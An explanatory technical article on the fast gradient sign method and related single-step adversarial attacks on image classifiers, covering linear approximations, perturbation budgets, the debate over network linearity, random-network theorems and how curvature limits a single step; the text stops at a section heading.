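# Single-step gradient-sign attacks and the random step before the gradient

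## Losses, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Single-step gradient-sign attacks produce such inputs with little computation. They compute one gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's measure of error changes with each pixel, and then move every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that should increase the error. The first such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), dates from 2014. Researchers have used it to test image classifiers and to train classifiers that withstand attack, and since 2017 many of them have changed the image by a small random amount before computing the gradient. All of these methods rely on the gradient at one point being a good approximation of the gradient a short distance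 away.

### From class scores to a loss

A classifier takes an input x and returns a label. For an image, x is a list of brightness values, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Research on these attacks often uses three image collections. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 784 grey pixels each. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures from ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so x has 3,072 coordinates. ImageNet holds larger photographs from a thousand classes.

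A neural network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct, and 1.41 if the second class is correct and the prediction is therefore wrong.

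An attacker wants the model to predict a wrong label, and a high loss is a fairly close proxy for that. If the loss is below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) means the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class has more and the prediction is wrong. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Attackers use the loss because it changes smoothly, whereas the predicted label stays constant and then jumps, which gives them no slope to follow.

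### Two gradients of the same function

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the model's parameters θ, the input x and the correct label y. Training repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves the parameters a small step downhill, while the images stay fixed. An attack changes the image instead and keeps θ fixed, so it needs the slope of the loss with respect to each coordinate of x. These slopes form the input gradient g, a vector with one entry for each brightness value in the image. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for carrying slopes backwards through a network's layers, computes either gradient with roughly the computation of one forward pass and one backward pass.

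A toy model with two pixels shows the difference between the weight gradient and the input gradient. Let the score of the correct class be 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the score of the other class be 0. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the correct class has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so the loss is 0.47. The gradient with respect to the two weights, 3 and −2, is (−0.19, −0.19), so a training step would raise both weights. The input gradient is (−1.13, 0.76), so an attacker would darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

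### How large a change counts as small

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Most work on single-step attacks limits the max norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, and calls this limit the budget, ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated this choice by the precision of digital images. Images stored with eight bits per value lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to differences too small to store.

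The budgets used in practice are much larger than that. At ε = 8/255, a value stored as 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image can independently change by up to 8 levels too. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used 16/256 on ImageNet, which is about 16 brightness levels in each direction. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, created a public leaderboard of defended models with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on a breakdown of single-step training, still tests at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

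Two other norms measure the total change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the absolute-sum norm adds up the sizes of the changes. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has a max norm of 0.031, a Euclidean norm of 1.74 and an absolute sum of 96. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, all three norms equal 1. A max-norm budget of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, and an absolute-sum budget of 1 allows only the second. RobustBench allows a Euclidean norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) runs attacks at Euclidean budgets from 0.1 to 2 and absolute-sum budgets from 1 to 10.

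None of these norms fully matches human judgment of whether two pictures are the same. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and that seems the right way to read every figure measured under such a budget.

### Finding adversarial examples the slow way

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that makes a network assign x + r to a chosen wrong label l, with all pixels staying between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they turned the demand for a wrong label into a penalty and minimised

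c·|r| + L(θ, x + r, l).

The loss here is computed for the wrong label l, so lowering it moves the prediction towards l. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, r stays tiny and the label does not change, and if it is too low, the label changes but r is larger than necessary. They therefore searched over c and ran L-BFGS for every value they tried. L-BFGS is an optimiser that computes many gradients in sequence and uses them to estimate roughly how the function curves.

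The search succeeded on every network tested. Two small MNIST networks with test errors of about 1.6% fell to 0% accuracy on their training images after an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Gaussian noise of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in the same two networks. In another comparison, accuracy was still 51% under noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable. A random displacement alone is a very poor attack because the damage comes almost entirely from the choice of direction. An average change of 0.0065, less than two brightness levels, made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label assorted photographs as "ostrich".

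The method was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a laptop at more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network, against 0.18 seconds for the gradient-sign method. At those speeds, a single pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about a month with the slow method and two and a half hours with the gradient-sign method, although the gradient-sign perturbations were about five times as long. The slow method was therefore impractical for generating fresh adversarial examples at every step of training, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave its slowness as part of the reason why nobody had experimented extensively with such training.

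### Attacks with and without access to the model

Both methods need the model's own gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute this gradient. A black-box attacker may have only partial knowledge of the model, or can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. This attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on another model and applies it to the target.

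Transfer works because different networks tend to fail on the same inputs, though the early evidence is more mixed than usually described. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations computed on one network caused 26.2% errors in a differently shaped network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, where noise of similar size caused 2.4%. When they scaled the same perturbations up from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The networks did share a weakness, but exploiting it took larger perturbations. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier Inception v3 with a single-step method at a budget of 16/256. Perturbations from its own gradient gave an error rate of 69.6%, and perturbations from the related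 Inception v4 gave 43.8%.

A transfer attack can also serve as a check on white-box results. If a model withstands perturbations computed from its own gradient, but a perturbation computed on another model causes it to err, then damaging perturbations exist that the white-box attack did not find.

### The straight-line approximation and curvature

To get by with one gradient, an attacker replaces the loss near x by a straight line. The tool is the first-order Taylor approximation, which takes the value of a function at one point, adds slope times distance, and ignores everything else. Take a loss that depends on a single brightness value, and suppose that moving this value by δ gives

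L = 0.40 + 2δ − 20δ².

At δ = 0 the loss is 0.40 and the slope is 2, so the approximation is 0.40 + 2δ.

| Move δ | Straight-line estimate | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.418 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the smallest move. At 0.05, the loss increases by only half the predicted amount. The loss peaks there and falls back to its starting value at 0.10.

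The discrepancy comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In this example the slope starts at 2 and falls by 40 per unit of δ, reaching zero at δ = 0.05. The error of the straight-line estimate is 20δ², half the curvature times the square of the distance, so doubling the budget doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the error. If the loss has no curvature within the budget, it is locally linear there and the estimate is exact.

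With many coordinates the approximation reads

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where each coordinate contributes its own slope times its own change. With two coordinates one can picture a flat sheet touching a curved surface at one point. Curvature then depends on direction, and a loss can run almost straight along one line through the image and bend sharply along another. The input gradient contains no information about this. Two losses can share the same value and the same gradient at x, and one can keep rising to the edge of the budget while the other turns down almost at once.

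### Training against an attack

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the parameters fixed and finds the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, one runs an attack on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the perturbed images, and takes an ordinary training step. An attack that uses ten gradients makes each step take about eleven times as much computation as normal training, while an attack that uses one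 gradient only doubles the computation.

If the loss in the brackets is small for every image, no allowed perturbation can cause a large loss. Mądry and colleagues stress this guarantee, but it holds only for the true maximum. An actual attack may find a weaker perturbation, in which case training minimises a loss below the worst case. Training can reduce this loss either by making the model resistant or by making the attack worse at finding the maximum.

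### Counting failures

Attack papers usually report an error rate, the share of perturbed inputs that the model gets wrong. Defence papers report robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the allowed set. Computing this exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The attack may have missed a perturbation that would change the result, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak attack overstates robustness. The 69.6% error rate of Inception v3 at 16/256 means that its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 30.4%.

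A robust accuracy means little without the attack and the budget. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that withstood the previous ones. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced this model, reports 78.21% under a single attack of 50 gradient steps. The budget has a much larger effect. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), smaller CIFAR-10 networks trained against a ten-step attack reach 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

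A single-step attack approximates the inner maximisation with the least computation. When it fails, an attacker can try another method that may still succeed, but to someone using it to train or test a model, the failure looks the same as robustness. The practical questions are therefore how close to linear the loss must be within the perturbation budget for one gradient to be enough, whether training keeps it that way, and whether computing the gradient from a better starting point can help when it does not.

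## One step from a linear approximation of the loss (2014)

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM in 2014 by treating the loss as linear within the budget. If the loss were exactly linear there, an attacker could find the worst perturbation from one gradient, without a search.

### The worst step for a linear loss

In the approximation L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, the term L(x) does not depend on the perturbation. The attacker therefore has to

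maximise g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

Because a max-norm budget limits each coordinate separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. In both cases the term equals ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the sign function, which is then zero, leaves the pixel alone. Collecting the terms gives

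δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The sizes of the slopes determine the predicted gain but do not affect the perturbation. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 changes by as much as one with a slope of 10.

The perturbed values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so most implementations clip them back. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe this as an option in CleverHans, a widely used collection of attacks. (Their printed formula lacks the sign function. Taken literally, it describes a step along the gradient, which can move some pixels by more than ε.)

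An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t can compute the loss for t and take a step to reduce it, which gives x − ε·sign(g), where g is now the gradient of that loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, present FGSM in this form and note that its inventors designed it for speed. FGSM does not look for the smallest perturbation that works, and it moves nearly every pixel by the full ε even when half of that would change the label.

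### A classifier for which the step is exact

Logistic regression computes a score z = w·x + b and turns it into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for one of two classes. With w = (2, −3, 1), b = 0 and an input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) that belongs to this class, the score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.27 times the weights, or (−0.54, 0.81, −0.27).

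With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third values and raises the second, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, to 0.4, and the loss rises to 0.513. With ε = 0.2, the score drops to −0.2 and the prediction is wrong.

The straight-line estimate of the loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.475, so this loss does curve. The step is still exactly optimal, because the loss rises whenever the score falls, and the score is linear in the inputs, so no other perturbation in the box lowers the score as much. More generally, if no slope changes sign anywhere within the budget, the loss keeps rising along every coordinate up to the edge, and FGSM finds the true maximum. This condition is weaker than linearity, which helps explain how the method can succeed on losses with noticeable curvature.

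### Steps for other budgets

Under a Euclidean budget, a large change to one coordinate leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most |g||δ|, where |·| is Euclidean length, with equality when the gradient g and the step δ point the same way. The best step is therefore ε·g/|g|, and the predicted gain is ε|g|.

Under an absolute-sum budget, each unit of change buys an increase equal to the slope of the coordinate on which the attacker spends it. The attacker does best to spend everything on the steepest coordinate, for a predicted gain of ε times the largest absolute slope. In the logistic example, a budget of 0.2 has these effects:

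| Norm | Best step | Drop in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Euclidean | (−0.107, 0.160, −0.053) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Absolute sum | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Only the max-norm step changes the label. This is unsurprising because the max-norm box of size 0.2 contains every perturbation the other two budgets allow.

Two multi-step attacks in CleverHans build on these variants. DeepFool repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear one and moves the input to the nearest boundary in Euclidean distance. The saliency-map attack ranks input values by how much they raise a target class's score and lower the others, changes the top two, and repeats.

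### Many small changes that add up

If a linear classifier has n weights with an average absolute size of m, a sign step with budget ε shifts its score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though ε stays the same.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.007, each value shifts the score by only 0.00007, but together they shift it by about 10.5. In logistic regression, that can raise a probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On that network's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

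Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The sign step produces a shift √n times as large, here 388 times. This explains the earlier observation that noise hardly disturbs networks that a much smaller chosen perturbation can fool.

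### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mostly on MNIST at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range and about eight times the budget that later became standard for CIFAR-10. They justified this choice on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or background, and that people can still read the digits after such a change.

A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on perturbed ones. The other models they attacked included several that one might have expected to resist:

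| Model | Data and ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (a deep Boltzmann machine) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
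| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on errors |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, so a maxout network is piecewise linear. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with budgets on a 0-to-1 scale.

Averaging twelve networks hardly helped. Perturbations computed on only one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. The RBF network was the exception. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so it behaves very differently from a linear function. It still made many errors, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits.

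### Training on the perturbed images

For logistic regression, training against the worst perturbation requires no separate attack. With labels y of 1 and −1, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y·z)).

The budget enters as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Weight decay adds a similar penalty as a separate term, but here the penalty is inside the loss function and fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found a large difference in practice. Maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, whereas those trained with absolute-sum weight decay on the first layer got stuck at over 5% error on the training set, even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

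The closed form also applies to norms other than the max norm. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses it for linear classifiers with any decreasing convex loss and for budgets that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. A matrix Σ describes those directions, and √(wᵀΣw) replaces the sum of absolute weights, up to a scaling constant. If Σ is the same in all directions, this is the Euclidean length of w.

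Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM again at every training step and minimised the average of the losses on the original and perturbed images. They first aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. In the original maxout network, test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the layers from 240 to 1,600 units and used the error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training. Test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, about the same as the best earlier result of 0.79%.

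Resistance to the attack improved far more. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original network caused 19.6% errors in the newly trained one, slightly more than perturbations from its own gradient. By the transfer check described earlier, this is a faint sign that its own gradient no longer pointed to the worst perturbation, but it drew little attention at the time. The 17.9% measures error under FGSM alone, and later multi-step attacks broke networks trained this way.

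Training with random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, barely different from the 89.4% without any defence. Such noise shifts a linear score by zero on average, and with 784 equally weighted pixels, a typical shift under the plus-or-minus noise is only 1/28 of the shift from the sign step. Often the noise lowers the loss. Training therefore almost never includes a difficult example, even though every FGSM perturbation lies in the same box as the noise. These controls did not test noise as a starting point for a gradient step, a use that came later.

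### Are networks too linear?

Researchers had first suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that these examples might form tiny pockets spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. A test image would almost never fall into a pocket but would always have one nearby.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges because these are easier to train. The most common example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of such components should be vulnerable to small changes adding up, just as a linear classifier is.

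"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the success of FGSM as its main evidence that networks behave almost linearly. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, a step along a single straight line would reach one only by luck. The paper also moves one MNIST digit along the sign direction over a wide range of ε and plots the ten class scores. The scores follow straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over long stretches. This is direct evidence of near-linear behaviour, but only for one digit and one network.

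Transfer between models also tested the linear account. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier that one would fit to the same data, they should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the corresponding cases. The lower agreement fits the linear account, but a model so unlike a linear one still agreed often enough to leave part of the transfer unexplained, as Goodfellow and colleagues conceded.

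The explanation gained support. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that it appeared to be true, and used it to explain the failure of defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on another network's softened outputs.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the shift w·δ and the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays constant.

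To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Per pixel, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.16 in both cases, so having fifty times as many dimensions did not help the attacker.

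Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about how w·x grows with n. When a digit image is enlarged, each new pixel copies its neighbours and pushes the score in the same direction as they do, so the score grows in proportion to n. If positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, the score grows only like √n, and the attacker gains from every added dimension. Tanay and Griffin's experiment does not rule out this kind of cancellation in deep networks.

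Their next example shows that linearity is not sufficient either. They generated images of 100 by 100 pixels with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and must produce what is really an image of the other class to go convincingly past it. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples in any useful sense, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

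Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the observation that natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier must separate the classes on that sheet, but training does little to restrict the boundary elsewhere, so the boundary may lie at a very shallow angle to the data.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The classes sit at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, while x₂ varies by only about 0.001 around zero. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from both classes. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 gives the same labels to essentially all the data, since 10x₂ is only about 0.01, but is about ten times closer to each class, at a distance of 1/√101, or roughly 0.1. In a Gaussian example with variances of 1 and 0.000001, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of just 0.2% of the data.

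They measured the tilt by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On MNIST they varied how strongly the SVM penalised large weights. With the strongest regularisation the angle was about 4 degrees, and the perturbations were visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With weak regularisation the angle reached 83 degrees, the SVM overfitted, and small, noise-like perturbations were enough to fool it. These perturbations resembled those that fool deep networks on ImageNet, so they conjectured that adversarial examples in deep networks also result from overfitting along directions in which the data barely vary.

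It remained a conjecture. They knew of no regularisation that would work for deep networks as it did for the SVM. Even for the SVM, it failed after an ordinary preprocessing step, rescaling each pixel to the same variance. The most accurate classifier then had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of 86 degrees. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep the perturbed images closer to the sheet of natural ones.

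Goodfellow and colleagues called linearity a sufficient cause of the boundary being so close, which seems to me too strong. This objection doesn't count against FGSM as a method, because a tilted linear classifier is still linear and a gradient step against it is still exact.

 

### Theorems for random networks

Mathematicians have since proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, the state of a network before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons and a single output whose sign gives the class. The input has a Euclidean length of √n, as it would if a typical coordinate had size 1. With high probability, three things hold:

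- The output is of roughly constant size, however large n is.
- The gradient of the output also has a roughly constant length.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √n.

If the output were linear, the first two facts would mean that a step of constant length along the gradient could change the output's sign. Such a step is shorter than the input by a factor of about √n. By the third fact, the output is nearly linear over this step. For smooth activation functions, the curvature is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the error of the linear approximation over the step vanishes as n grows.

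The proof for smooth activations holds for widths up to almost exponential in n. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so for these networks Bubeck and colleagues show instead that a short step switches few neurons. That proof holds for widths from about n·log²n to about exp(n^0.24). Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham had earlier covered ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs, but with many gradient steps. In simulations with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and neurons, a single step changed the output's sign for all 10,000 combinations of network and input.

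Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They prove that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign of the output for any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The constants worsen quickly with depth. They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary, because extremely deep and wide random networks compute almost the same output for every input of a given length, so changing the input doesn't flip the output's sign. Their theorem for this case requires at least n³ layers, where n is the number of input dimensions. That is about 480 million layers for an MNIST digit, so the exception doesn't affect networks used in practice.

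Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function whose slope does not grow too fast. They could do this because they only had to show that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, not in other directions around the input.

These theorems all concern Euclidean steps along the gradient, whereas FGSM takes a sign step. If the gradient changes little whichever way the input moves, as in Bubeck and colleagues' setting, a sign step of the same Euclidean length should work almost as well. It achieves about 80% of the gradient step's gain if the gradient's components are roughly Gaussian. We can't infer this from near-linearity along the gradient direction alone.

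The larger gap is that Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear once training has changed their weights. Montanari and Wu mention one result for trained networks. Vardi and colleagues show that two-layer ReLU networks that fit their training data perfectly are not robust, but they assume at most √n training examples, where n is the input dimension. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the limit would be 28 images, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

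## How curvature limits a single step (2015 to 2017)

Whether or not training preserves the near-linearity of random networks, one can calculate how much a single step loses when the loss bends. The calculation adds the next term of the Taylor approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j moves. The product δᵀHδ multiplies every entry by the changes to its two pixels and adds up the results. FGSM takes the step δ = εp, where p = sign(g), so

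gain ≈ ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + ½ε² pᵀHp.

The first part is the gain under the linear approximation. In the second part, pᵀHp is the second derivative of the loss along the line that FGSM follows.

### A step that passes the peak

Suppose the absolute slopes add up to 60 and pᵀHp is −3000. The slope along p then starts at 60 and falls by 3000 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero at a distance of 0.02, or about five brightness levels.

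| Step size | Straight-line gain | Gain with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 4/255 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 8/255 | 1.88 | 0.41 |

The full step of 8/255 goes past the peak and raises the loss by a third less than a step of 0.02 does. A step of 0.04 returns the loss to its starting value. The error grows with the square of the budget, so its share of the straight-line estimate doubles from 39% at 4/255 to 78% at 8/255. By 16/255 the quadratic approximation has failed too, and the formula gives a fall of 2.1 in the loss. Cross-entropy is never negative, so that fall is impossible if the loss starts below 2.1.

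These numbers can arise even if no single pixel has an unusual effect, because small slopes add up over pixels and small second derivatives add up over pairs of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the numbers correspond to an average slope of 0.02 per value and an average of −0.0003 over the 9.4 million entries of H, after adjusting for the signs in p.

Only downward curvature reduces the attacker's gain. With pᵀHp = +3000, the step of 8/255 would gain 3.36. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) uses the second-order approximation to derive two bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and both shrink as upward curvature grows.

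Shortening the step does not recover everything that FGSM loses. For example, if two pixels have slopes of 40 and 20, and only the second slope changes, by −3000 per unit, the totals along p are again 60 and −3000. The best perturbation moves the first pixel by the full 8/255 and the second by only 0.0067, where its slope reaches zero. This perturbation gains 1.32, more than twice as much as the best step along p.

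An attacker can find this point by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Once the second pixel passes 0.0067, its slope turns negative and the next step moves it back. The max-norm attack in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) instead takes the sign of g + Hv, the gradient of the quadratic approximation at the current perturbation v. Both methods need more computation than calculating one gradient.

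### Kinks in ReLU networks

Unlike the smooth curve in this example, a ReLU network bends abruptly, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input turns positive. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a neuron's boundary as the set of network inputs for which the value entering its ReLU is exactly zero. These boundaries divide the space of images into linear regions, within which every class score is a linear function of the pixels. At a boundary, the scores stay continuous but their gradient jumps. A loss whose gradient jumps in this way is called non-smooth.

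Suppose the loss rises along p with a slope of 60 until the distance reaches 0.01, where a neuron switches on and changes the slope to −40. The loss peaks at 0.60 above its starting value, but after a step of 8/255 it is 0.25 below that value. At the original image, the slope is 60 and the second derivative is zero, so the turn cannot be detected from any derivative computed there.

Many small jumps in slope can approximate a smooth curve. If the slope drops by 3 at every 0.001 of distance, the loss closely follows the curve in the table. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in untrained networks the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and reports that the number of regions stays roughly constant during training. A step through a large network therefore probably crosses many kinks, and the loss stays nearly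 straight only if the jumps are small or cancel out. The paper introducing the training method *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM varied smoothly as a small budget grew, though it did not always fall. SORA relies on this smoothness when it fits a quadratic curve to the loss to choose the step size.

Softmax and the logarithm add smooth curvature on top of the kinks. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives H for ReLU networks in closed form. Let aᵢ be the slope of class i's score along some direction v, and qᵢ the probability of that class. Within one region,

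vᵀHv = Σ qᵢaᵢ² − (Σ qᵢaᵢ)².

This is the variance of the score slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. It is never negative, so softmax can only curve the loss upward. In the earlier logistic example, adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.475 to 0.510, close to the actual loss of 0.513.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that H has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in a ReLU network except at the kinks. They concluded that the attacker's maximisation is free of saddle points "almost everywhere". That is true, but the kinks are where the trouble lies. A loss without kinks in the budget would never fall below its straight-line estimate, so FGSM would gain at least as much as predicted. If it gains less on a ReLU network, the step must have crossed kinks. (In networks with smooth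 activation functions, the scores themselves can curve in either direction.)

The variance formula also predicts almost no softmax curvature where a network is nearly certain, because one class then has nearly all the probability. Yao and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of H for a CIFAR-10 network that classified all its training images correctly. The eigenvalue was between 1.4 and 5.2 on training images and between 100 and 240 on test images, depending on the training batch size.

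### One step and many steps on ImageNet

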